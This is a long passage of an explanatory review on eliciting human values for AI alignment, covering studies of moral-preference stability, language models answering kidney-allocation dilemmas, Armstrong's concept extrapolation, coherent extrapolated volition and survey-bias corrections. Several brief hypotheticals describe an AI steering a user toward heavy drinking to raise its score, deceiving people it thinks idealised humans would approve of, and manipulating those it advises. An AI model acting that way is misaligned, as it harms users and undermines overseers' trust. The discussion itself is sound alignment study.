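Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, had already found that answers about driverless cars depend on whether people are asked what is moral or what they would buy. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, 259 people imagined themselves in the car with another person, such as a relative, and rated how likely they would be to buy it. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that always protected its passengers.

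Both answers are stated preferences about imagined situations. Nobody bought a car, so the answers can't be used to compare what people say with what they do.

Bonnefon and colleagues call the result a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person is tempted not to. People in such dilemmas often welcome a law that binds everybody, but these respondents did not. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without government regulation and 21 with a rule that required it to minimise casualties. Unwillingness to be the only one making the sacrifice therefore can't fully explain their answers.

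A developer who fitted weights to the moral answers could produce a car that most people admire but few would ride in. Asking the same question again wouldn't reveal this, because people might give both answers just as firmly every time.

### Asking about the same patients again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues invited people back for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients, and six of those pairs appeared in every session. To keep people from recognising the repeated pairs, the researchers changed which patient was on the left and the order of the features.

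Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three hard. In one hard pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The two also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work.

The researchers measured *response stability* as the share of a person's answers to a pair that matched the answer they gave more often. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure was 50%. *Response instability* is the remainder, 20% in this example. In the larger of two studies, the 52 people whose answers the researchers analysed averaged at least 99% stability on the easy pairs and 86–88% on the hard ones. Five people never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

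The measure can make people seem more consistent than they are. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time and departs from it at random, two of their answers to that question will contradict each other about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

Careless clicking doesn't explain much of this. A message asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For the hard pair described above, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones. The number of differences between the patients seemed to matter little, since people were still 99% stable on one easy pair that differed in all five features. Answers changed most when the two patients' weighted totals were close.

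Close calls reveal the most about how people weigh different considerations, but people are also more likely to change their answers to them. If patient A would gain more years and also has more dependents, a person who cares about both will choose A whether she thinks a dependent is worth one year or twenty. Only a case where one patient would gain more years and the other has more dependents can reveal how much weight she gives each.

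Keswani and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the earlier study, then ran a bigger one. They invited people to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and described each patient by eight features. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time. The rate varied with the pair and was higher when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who keep returning to a repetitive survey may well be more careful than those who drop out, so ordinary raters could change their answers more often.

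Averaging across many people removes some of the problem. Suppose 70% of the public really favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. A survey would then show 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14, or about 64%, in favour of A. This understates support for A but still correctly shows that most people favour A. An assistant that serves one person can't average across people in this way.

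### Changed answers and changed priorities

A person can change her answers without changing her priorities. The woman in the example always counts a dependent as worth five years, but because the two patients score almost equally, the model predicts that she will choose A 38% of the time.

Her priorities can also change without much effect on the answers a researcher happens to repeat. Suppose her weight for a dependent falls from 0.5 to 0.2. She would now lean slightly towards A in the original pair, since 0.1 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1. But if A had both the extra years and the two dependents, she would favour A with either weight, and a researcher who repeated only that pair would see no change.

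Keswani and colleagues call this second kind of change *model instability*. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, had the models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond what chance would produce:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs when chance would give 50%, stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

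Models fitted to a person's choices can disagree even when the person is perfectly consistent, because 60 choices are too few to determine exactly how the person decides. To account for this, Boerstler and colleagues simulated decision-makers who always followed a fixed list of priorities. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated decision-maker agreed about 88% of the time. For real people, agreement was about 80%, so only about eight of the 20 percentage points of disagreement need to be explained by people changing.

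Models of different people agreed 73–75% of the time, hardly less often than models of the same person. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. The researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, but fitted the models of the same person to one session each, and a model fitted to less data makes more errors.

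Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on each measure, so "stable" here means only that a participant was in the more stable half.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | How they seemed to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
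| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and shifted weight between them |

The last group was the hardest for AI models to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. They also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. It did worse than the small network for every group, and its error rate was 5 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. Predictions for the last group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

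Some of that error is unavoidable. If a man gives his usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time, a model that always predicts his usual answer will be wrong 14% of the time. More computing power won't reduce that error unless other information indicates when he will answer differently. Random changes in his answers will also make the fitted weights fluctuate, so some of the 153 people in the last group may have had steady priorities all along.

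### Philosophers and the order of the questions

A developer might hope to get steadier answers from experts. Keswani and colleagues point out that their participants were laypeople and that medical professionals might decide differently. For moral dilemmas in general, the obvious experts are philosophers, many of whom have studied these cases for years.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. The order influenced both groups' judgements to a similar degree. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, even though such principles are supposed to correct judgements about cases.

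*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* tested whether expertise and reflection reduce bias in moral judgements. In the study, 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects judged two trolley problems, one with a switch and one that involved pushing or dropping a person into the path of a runaway boxcar. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question.

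Participants also read about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Some read the same options described in terms of how many would die. People generally prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

Order and wording affected philosophers' answers as much as those of the other academics. Neither expertise, the enforced delay, nor having held a stable opinion beforehand reduced these effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings about philosophers.

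Fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect, so these experiments are weak evidence of what a philosopher would conclude after a month with the problem. They also compared people who saw different versions, rather than asking the same people again. But they do show that a stable answer can still be biased. If a developer always asks about lives saved, people may give the same cautious answer every week, and the data will not show that the word "die" would have changed it. The kidney researchers shuffled the order of everything on the screen, so any tendency to favour whatever came first would have shown up in their results as instability. Their participants may look less consistent than those in a survey with a fixed order simply because the fixed order hides this tendency.

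### Telling noise from learning

Response stability on its own can't separate a person who wavers from one who has changed her mind. Imagine two people who see the same pair six times:

- The first chooses A, B, A, A, B, A.
- The second chooses A, A, A, A, B, B.

Both people's answers are 67% stable, but only the second person seems to have changed her mind, like the respondent who came to think of alcoholism as an illness. If she has, the developer should give her later answers more weight, to avoid preserving a view she no longer holds. If she was wavering like the first person, the developer should use all six answers, to avoid mistaking two stray answers for a change of mind.

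The order of someone's answers is, by itself, weak evidence that they changed their mind. There are 15 ways to arrange four As and two Bs, so someone who gave those answers in random order would give both Bs last one time in 15. Among hundreds of people, a developer would find many apparent changes of mind that were due to chance.

A respondent's answers to other comparisons can help show whether a changed answer reflects a changed view. If she has really changed her view of alcoholism, drinking should count for less in dozens of other comparisons, while the weights on waiting time and dependents stay about the same. The time between her answers also matters. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice within a session of about 22 minutes, and someone who switches and switches back in that time has probably not changed her moral views.

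Even a lasting change in one direction may not reflect learning. The participants with the most stable answers relied more heavily on a single feature as the study went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Tiredness should wear off between sessions, so researchers could test for it by checking whether participants consider more features again at the start of each session.

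People whose answers kept changing are just as hard to interpret. They may still have been forming a preference as they answered, or they may have thought that a decision with lives at stake should be reconsidered each time. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person may be indifferent between two patients, in which case choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday is consistent with her view.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone's answers changed, and that researchers need to collect reasons as well. Letting participants answer "I don't know" would also help with some of the ambiguity, but the reasons people give may be inaccurate. Participants who had finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and the ratings matched their choices least well for the people whose answers were most stable. These people seem to have named more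 features than they used. The evidence is borderline, but it suggests that a person can follow a simple rule very reliably and still describe it wrongly.

### How AI choices compare with people's

An AI system trained on uncertain answers can appear certain. In the example, the model of the woman estimates a 62% chance that she would choose patient B, but a system that always picks her more likely choice will pick B every time.

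Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared language models with people on 14 dilemmas about who should get a kidney. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice. The researchers gave each of eight models the same dilemmas 60 times. The share of answers that went against the model's own usual choice or the human majority's ranged from 0.2% to 6% across models. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

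The percentage for people reflects how much they disagreed with one another, while the percentage for models reflects how consistently each model answered the same question when asked repeatedly, so each person could have been as decisive as the models. But Dickerson and colleagues also ran a version in which respondents could choose to flip a coin. People used that option across most of the dilemmas, and the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" or "Both patients are too similar" made little difference for most models.

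Training on human choices partly helped. The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree. When the training data included coin flips, the models learned to flip coins roughly as often as people did, but mostly on different decisions. Over 60% of the models' undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided.

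### Models of how people decide

The weighted sum may itself be part of the problem, because many people don't decide by adding up weights. Some care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, and others just count how many features favour each patient. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, designed models that can learn such rules. Instead of multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, they let the data determine a curve, *h*, for each feature:

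ln(P(A) / P(B)) = [*h*₁(A's years) − *h*₁(B's years)] + [*h*₂(A's dependents) − *h*₂(B's dependents)]

If *h*₂ jumps between zero dependents and one but is flat after that, the person cares only whether there are any dependents. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

One participant from the first study by Boerstler and colleagues seemed to decide in this way. Whether a patient had one dependent or none made a big difference to the participant's choices, but a second dependent made little difference. Past crimes hardly mattered, and the years a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The new model predicted this participant's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for the ordinary weighted sum. Across all participants the two methods were about equally accurate, at roughly 90%, so the new model's benefit is that it shows the rule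 a person uses.

Knowing the rule a person follows could also keep researchers from wrongly concluding that her judgements are unstable. Suppose she cares only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. If a researcher fits a straight line to her answers, the slope will depend on which patients she saw that day, so her weights will seem to change between sessions even though she followed the same rule each time.

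The new models still make people's decisions look more consistent than they are. They assume, for example, that it makes no difference which patient appears first, which isn't always true of real decisions. Cousins and colleagues ask whether a system built this way follows the process people actually use or an idealised version of it. Unlike a list of weights, the curve gives the participant who ignored life gained whenever a patient had dependents a chance to object. They might defend what it shows, or they might be embarrassed and want the system to do something else.

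## Which judgement counts in situations no one has met

Researchers can test a model that predicts which patient someone would give a kidney to by showing her another pair of patients. They can't do this for a situation nobody has been in, such as living alongside computer copies of dead relatives. A powerful AI system might help bring about such a situation, and what its users have said about their present lives would be a poor guide to what they would want in it. The system's developers would have to decide whether it should follow what people think now, what they would think once they were in that situation, or what they would think if they understood more.

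### Three answers about being poor

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, illustrates the problem with someone who isn't poor, whom we can call Martin. Three things are true of him:

- If Martin became poor, he would put spending ahead of saving.
- Martin says that if he were poor, he would put saving ahead of spending.
- Martin also says that if he were poor, he would ask his personal accountant for the best savings plan for poor people.

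Armstrong calls each of these a *partial preference*, a preference within someone's mental picture of the world that compares situations in one respect and ignores the rest. He wants an AI to gather many partial preferences, weight them by strength and combine them into a single ranking of possible worlds. The AI must therefore determine how much each of Martin's three partial preferences should count.

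The remark about the accountant is the easiest to discount, because it rests on a false picture of poverty. Martin's belief that he would save is a real preference he holds now, but it would change if he became poor. An assistant that enforced it might lock away his savings when he needed them for a new boiler, and he would resent that his former self had decided for him.

The poor Martin would know what poverty is like, but the actual Martin doesn't have his preferences and may never have them. There is also no single set of preferences to follow instead, because they would depend on how Martin became poor. Medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each leave him with different priorities.

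An AI might also influence which preferences Martin ends up with. Suppose its score depends on how fully it satisfies whatever preferences he has later. It could satisfy 60% of his wishes after a bad investment, but 90% after years of heavy drinking, when he would want little except more drink. A system that only maximised its score would steer him towards drink. Developers can remove this incentive by scoring the AI against the preferences he has on a certain date, as Armstrong proposes, but then the AI is again guided by preferences Martin formed when he had never been poor.

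Merely asking about a remote situation can create a preference. Armstrong therefore favours short questions about situations only one step from people's present lives, since long descriptions could sway their answers. But short questions give less detail, and in the shock experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people's imagined choices came closer to real ones as the scenario became more detailed.

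Armstrong doesn't choose between the present Martin and the poor one. He wants a method of combining preferences that gives an acceptable result whichever Martin gets priority, but he has not yet specified one.

### When concepts come apart

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong (2019) calls a situation *morally distant* when ideas that normally go together no longer do. Slavery normally goes with force, misery and a wish to escape. If someone created a race of servants who sincerely wanted to serve, both "slave" and "willing" would describe them, and it would be unclear how much of our objection to slavery still applied.

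Some of our preferences would stay the same. We would still not want to be slaves ourselves, but there would be little point in freeing servants who wanted to stay. It is harder to say whether anyone should change the servants so that they wanted freedom.

Armstrong's other example is a technology that copies people's minds onto computers but loses something. Survival normally involves keeping one's memories, character and relationships all at once. If a copy of your grandmother had her sense of humour but only half her memories, an AI couldn't tell from your wish for her to live whether the copy fulfilled it.

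Moral distance is different from physical or technological distance. Armstrong thinks ancient China is morally further from us than *Star Wars* is, even for people in modern China. A future with spaceships and today's morality would be easy to judge, while a society in which people volunteered for slavery would be hard to judge even with no new technology. Moral distance also differs from psychological distance, because willing servants could live next door and still be morally distant from us.

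A modest technical advance can be enough to make a concept's old definition fail. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give the example of death, which people used to define as the heart stopping. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The year in which a scenario is set is therefore a poor guide to how morally distant it is.

### A default of staying away

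Armstrong proposes that an AI should initially treat morally distant situations as bad and avoid them. It should prefer non-conscious robots to willing slaves, and vat-grown meat to animals bred to want to be eaten. If it couldn't tell whether imperfect copies of people still counted as people, it should avoid a world that contained only such copies. Other preferences can outweigh this penalty. Armstrong notes that many old assumptions about sexuality no longer hold, and that people may, on reflection, be happy with the result.

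One reader of his post gave a good argument for the rule. An AI that picks whichever future it rates highest will tend to pick one that it has overrated. Suppose a familiar future is worth 10 and 20 strange ones are each worth 0, but the AI's estimates of the strange ones contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 6. Any one of them has about a 5% chance of looking better than the familiar future. The chance that at least one does is:

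1 − 0.9522^20 ≈ 0.62

Subtracting five points from every strange future would cut that chance to about 12%. The same reader argued that an AI that tracked its uncertainty wouldn't need a separate rule, because it would already mark down estimates it had little reason to trust. That works only if the AI can estimate how unreliable its estimates are, which is hard in situations it has never met.

The rule also requires someone to decide which situations are ambiguous. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong says that concepts shift all the time, and gives a car's new coat of paint as an example of a very slight shift. Nobody wants a penalty for that, but we need to use our values to decide which changes matter.

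A defender can reply that ambiguity is easier to notice than to resolve. An AI can detect that people who agree about the rights of adults disagree about embryos, without knowing who is right. However, looking for disagreement would miss cases in which everyone feels sure but nobody has understood the situation. Armstrong would give less weight to judgements about extreme situations even when the person making them is certain, but the designers would then have to decide what counts as extreme.

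Armstrong admits that his rule favours the present. Another reader asked him to imagine a world whose people are happier than we are but can't conceive of liberty. If we wouldn't make them like us, and wouldn't make ourselves like them, we may just be favouring whichever values we start with. Armstrong answered that he is trying to capture the values of actual humans, so he gives those values special status. This explains why an AI should start from our values, but not why it should resist changes to them.

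Women's suffrage is a harder test of Armstrong's rule. In the interview, he describes the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral idea. Yet an AI following his rule in 1776 might have penalised a world with women voters, because its voters would no longer all be men. He could reply that the penalty is only a starting point and that reflection would eventually have outweighed it, but some women would have died without the vote before then.

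### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they understood more. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred won't just hand him box A.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* extends this idea to all of humanity. It is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, to the extent that our wishes would then agree. It resembles reflective equilibrium, except that the AI predicts where reflection would lead instead of waiting for people to reflect.

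This would correct Martin's mistake about the accountant. It would also include his reaction to learning how poverty changes people's priorities. He might then agree that spending should come first, or he might still want to save and ask for help sticking to it. Either way, the AI would be following the judgement of a hypothetical Martin who is comfortable but fully understands poverty, rather than that of the current Martin or the one who might become poor.

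Yudkowsky saw that such predictions could go badly wrong, and suggested judging them by three measures:

- *spread*, or how unpredictable the person's extrapolated wishes are
- *muddle*, or how far they contradict each other
- *distance*, or how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now.

Distant wishes should count more as warnings than as instructions. If our far-future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, an AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If the predicted wishes become too unpredictable and contradictory, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess. In the same essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building in rules for how much influence each wish should have, because they might make a bad first design hard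 to replace.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which improved version of a person should have authority. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, while the egoist she would become would regard it as a revelation. Whether her better-informed self should have read the book depends on which of them is right. Asking what she would decide after ideal reflection doesn't help, because we would first need to know what ideal reflection includes.

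Yudkowsky's defenders could have the AI consider her both with and without the novel, treat any disagreement as spread, and act only where the two versions agree. The two versions would presumably agree that humanity shouldn't die out, but they might agree on little else. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values don't define a unique, fixed target for AI.

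Agreement could also be dangerous. *Position* (2026) points out that an AI would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans would approve of some well-meant deception. The paper would rule this out by making honesty a fixed constraint. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

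### Extending old concepts to new cases

Armstrong's later work makes the task smaller by dealing with one concept at a time. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept to new circumstances while keeping as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they began to define death by the brain instead of the heart. Some concepts have one obvious successor, as energy did after Einstein, but others have several. The old idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

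In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on a simple platform game. They trained an AI agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places. The standard agent kept going right and often ran past it.

Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and came up with both goals as possibilities. One version of it pursued the average of the two. For another, a person looked at a picture of each goal and chose the correct one, after which the agent practised on the new levels. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

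| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, with some jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

A single human answer helped considerably, although the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The test covered only one game, and everyone already knew that the aim was to get the coin. If the pictures instead showed contented servants and freed servants who missed their work, the person answering might not know which to choose.

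When nobody can choose, Armstrong suggests combining the possible meanings cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one option scores 100 on the first meaning and 1 on the second, while another scores 40 on both. The first has the higher average, but the logarithms favour the second:

ln 100 + ln 1 ≈ 4.6

ln 40 + ln 40 ≈ 7.4

This favours options that do reasonably well on every meaning. It fails when the meanings directly conflict. Creating willing servants may be such a case, if it is acceptable under one version of respect for others' wishes and wrong under another. Armstrong then has to fall back on avoiding the situation, and he suggests in the interview that we might choose not to create beings who would undermine a principle such as equal rights.

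In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith also accepts that extending a concept "well" is itself a value judgement. He thinks there may be no objectively correct extension in many cases, so an AI would have to extend concepts in ways that people would endorse. He adds that borderline cases often matter less. If it's unclear whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, the features that make it unclear may also give us less reason to care. This argument is much less reassuring when the borderline case is an imperfect copy of your grandmother.

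### Choices that can't wait

Situations no one has met can't always be avoided. When southern states began to leave the United States, it wasn't clear from the constitution whether a president could stop them. James Buchanan held that leaving was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it, while his successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop them. Armstrong cites this as a question that people had never settled in advance, and doing nothing would also have decided it.

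Armstrong's penalty doesn't help choose between options if it applies equally to all of them, because subtracting five points from each leaves their order unchanged. A defender could make the penalty larger for more ambiguous options, or favour choices that people can reverse. Yudkowsky similarly wants the AI to leave options open where humanity's wishes are unpredictable. But suppose a woman will die tonight unless doctors make an imperfect copy of her mind. Refusing can't be undone, and making the copy may be irreversible too if it wakes up as someone else. The doctors can ask her, but she has no more experience of being a copy than Martin has of being poor.

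An assistant that talks to people every day can't wait for a complete theory of ethics. Anthropic asks its Claude models to use judgement when morality is uncertain or disputed. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving the difficult philosophical questions.

Carlsmith thinks we can leave many of those questions, such as how to settle space, until better AI systems can help with them. He makes an exception for manipulation, because those systems could manipulate the people they were helping. Before developers rely on an AI's advice, they therefore need it to be able to tell persuasion from manipulation, including in cases too complicated for them to follow.

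## Ways of eliciting values that allow for these errors

Researchers cannot interview people who have lived as computer copies, but most of what an AI assistant needs to know concerns ordinary matters such as messages, money and time. Economists, decision analysts and AI researchers have developed ways of asking about such matters that reduce particular errors. Economists have the best evidence that their methods work, because they can compare people's answers with real payments.

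### Warnings, certainty and consequences

People tend to say they would pay more than they really do, and the simplest remedy is to warn them about it. Economists call such a warning *cheap talk*, a term from game theory for communication that commits nobody to anything. According to *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025), researchers using a full script tell people how respondents usually behave in hypothetical surveys, suggest why, and explain how the bias could mislead policymakers. They then ask people to answer as if the choice were real.

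Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that the warning lowers stated values by about 20% on average. If people would otherwise overstate what they pay by 35%, that nearly solves the problem:

1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08

If the warning lowers answers by 20%, people who would have overstated the amount by a factor of 2.5 will still give twice the real amount, and people who would have answered accurately will give an amount 20% too low. The second error may be small, since Penn and Hu also found that the warning works better where the real bias is larger.

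Researchers use the warning rather carelessly. Xhakollari and colleagues examined 172 articles that published their scripts, and only 10% of the scripts had all three parts. Twelve of the articles tested whether the warning worked, and three found it effective. But those three compared hypothetical answers given with and without a warning, so they show that people name lower prices after being told that prices tend to be too high, not that the lower prices are accurate. A study of apples that included real purchases found that the warning significantly lowered the price people gave for only one attribute and didn't remove the bias.

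A *certainty follow-up* targets people who say yes without being sure. After each yes, the researcher asks how certain the person is, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and counts only the confident answers as yes. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would pay £10 to clean up a river, but only 50 of them rate their certainty at 7 or above, and only 40 at 8 or above. The researcher would estimate that 50% would pay using a cut-off of 7, but 40% using a cut-off of 8. Without some real payments to compare with, the researcher can't tell which cut-off is better.

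A third approach aims to reduce the carelessness that comes from knowing an answer will have no effect. Researchers can make a survey *consequential* by telling people, truthfully, that it may influence what the government does and what they will have to pay. Where researchers control the outcome, they can also carry out one of each person's choices, picked at random, so that any answer might take effect.

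Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, collected 462 comparisons between hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.58 (mean 2.52) when researchers used no corrective technique, and 1.08 (mean 1.42) when they used one. Many of these figures come from different studies of different goods, so the techniques may not explain the whole difference, but they still reduced the bias in a statistical model designed to allow for differences between studies. The techniques worked better for private goods, while Penn and Hu found that cheap talk, which warns people about the bias, works better for public ones. A developer asking people how a public AI system should behave can't tell from these results how much such a warning would help.

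*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, reviews other techniques, including solemn oaths, budget reminders and extra time to think, and recommends that researchers always use at least one. It also points out that studies rarely compare hypothetical answers with choices in ordinary life. In most of the studies reviewed, people made the "real" choices in an experiment with some consequences attached, and only seven studies used choices that people had made without researchers influencing them.

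Cheap talk is hard to adapt to moral dilemmas because researchers have to warn people which way they err, and people erred in opposite directions in the experiments with mice and with children's meals. A warning that would have improved the answers in one experiment would have worsened them in the other. Adding detail about the situation, as in the electric shock experiments, avoids this problem, and so does a certainty follow-up.

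### Breaking a question into parts

A warning or an oath won't help a person who has no idea how to weigh dead fish against fishing jobs. Gregory and colleagues think that asking for a single price for a damaged lake demands too much at once, and they doubt that people have such prices in mind. In an experiment they describe, people compared deaths from various causes with a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard loss and the second group at 0.89 times, which values the death at about $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. Yet the two groups' ratings of 34 causes of death were closely correlated (0.94). People seemed to know which deaths they considered worse without having any dollar value in mind.

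The alternative that Gregory and colleagues propose has four steps:

1. Small groups of the people affected list everything that matters to them about the decision, while experts supply the facts. Each item gets a measure, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
2. The participants score the possible levels of each measure from 0 to 100 and say how much the full range of one measure matters compared with the full range of another.
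3. An analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see whether the conclusion changes.

The second step includes a check that the answers are consistent. Suppose Ruth is comparing three improvements to her assistant: keeping the company's staff from reading her messages, saving her an hour a week, and never interrupting her with permission boxes. She says keeping staff out matters twice as much as saving the hour, and saving the hour matters four times as much as avoiding interruptions. Keeping staff out should then matter 2 × 4 = 8 times as much as avoiding interruptions. If she says "three times" when the analyst asks her to compare those two directly, at least one of her answers has to change.

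The correction could decide which assistant she should have. One version saves the full hour without interruptions, but staff can read her messages. The other keeps staff out, saves half an hour and interrupts her. With weights of 8, 4 and 1, the totals are:

first version = 8 × 0 + 4 × 100 + 1 × 100 = 500

second version = 8 × 100 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 0 = 1,000

If the weight on keeping staff out is 3 instead of 8, the second version ties with the first at 500. An analyst who noticed this would spend the rest of the interview on that weight.

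The method should also reduce scope insensitivity, because people who score 2,000 and 4,000 dead fish on the same scale can hardly overlook the difference, though they may still have little idea how far apart the scores should be. Adding up the scores assumes that the value of one thing doesn't depend on the others, which would be wrong if Ruth minded interruptions only when the assistant saved her little time. The interviews also take so much work that Gregory and colleagues expected to use fewer than 100 people, whereas an ordinary survey might have thousands.

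In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel tried a similar method in two *public value forums* on West German energy policy, which combined a focus group with formal scoring of objectives and trade-offs. Participants' intuitive judgements often conflicted with the formal results. They were eager to resolve these conflicts and did so, tending to move towards more moderate policies. They may have come to understand their priorities better, or they may just have settled for something between the two results. The forums compared two kinds of stated judgement, so we can't tell from them whether either kind matched how participants voted or used energy. The forums were also expensive, and Keeney and colleagues thought they would mainly suit small groups of opinion leaders and stakeholders.

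### Interviews run by a language model

Language models could make long interviews much cheaper. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes and then predicted their answers to new questions. The method is meant to help when people's descriptions of what they want are vague or incomplete. GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about borderline cases it invented, and it could adapt each question to the previous answers.

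One topic was when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. In one interview, GPT-4 asked about stealing from a large corporation to feed a hungry family. The participant had no problem with that, but would have objected if the motive had been revenge on the corporation. Someone writing a general statement about theft might easily have left that condition out.

The study split 388 participants between three topics and several methods. In most comparisons, interviews led to better predictions than paragraphs people had written about their own preferences. For the bread question, interviews were clearly better than no information, but the groups were too small to show that interviews were better than the paragraphs. The new questions were also imaginary, so the study tested whether people's answers to some hypothetical questions predict their answers to others.

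Li and colleagues also found that people can misstate simple preferences. One participant wrote that a website should accept only email addresses ending in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer that asks for both a rule and some cases can notice such conflicts and ask about them.

Some recent studies draw more on everyday life. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for a month, then used a language model to infer their values from the conversations. The model's predictions of how they would fill in a 57-question values questionnaire matched their real answers moderately well, though it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants complained when it inferred too much from things they happened to mention. This method avoids invented scenarios,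 but the researchers judged it against the questionnaire, which is another self-report.

*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a role-playing game about privacy. After the game, a language model predicted how the players would answer ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. One question asked whether they would scan a code on a flyer outside a café to get a 50% discount. This decision is more familiar than those in most moral dilemmas, and the delay makes it harder for people to repeat what they said in the game. Putting up the flyer and seeing who scanned it would have been an even better test.

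### Voting on which value is wiser

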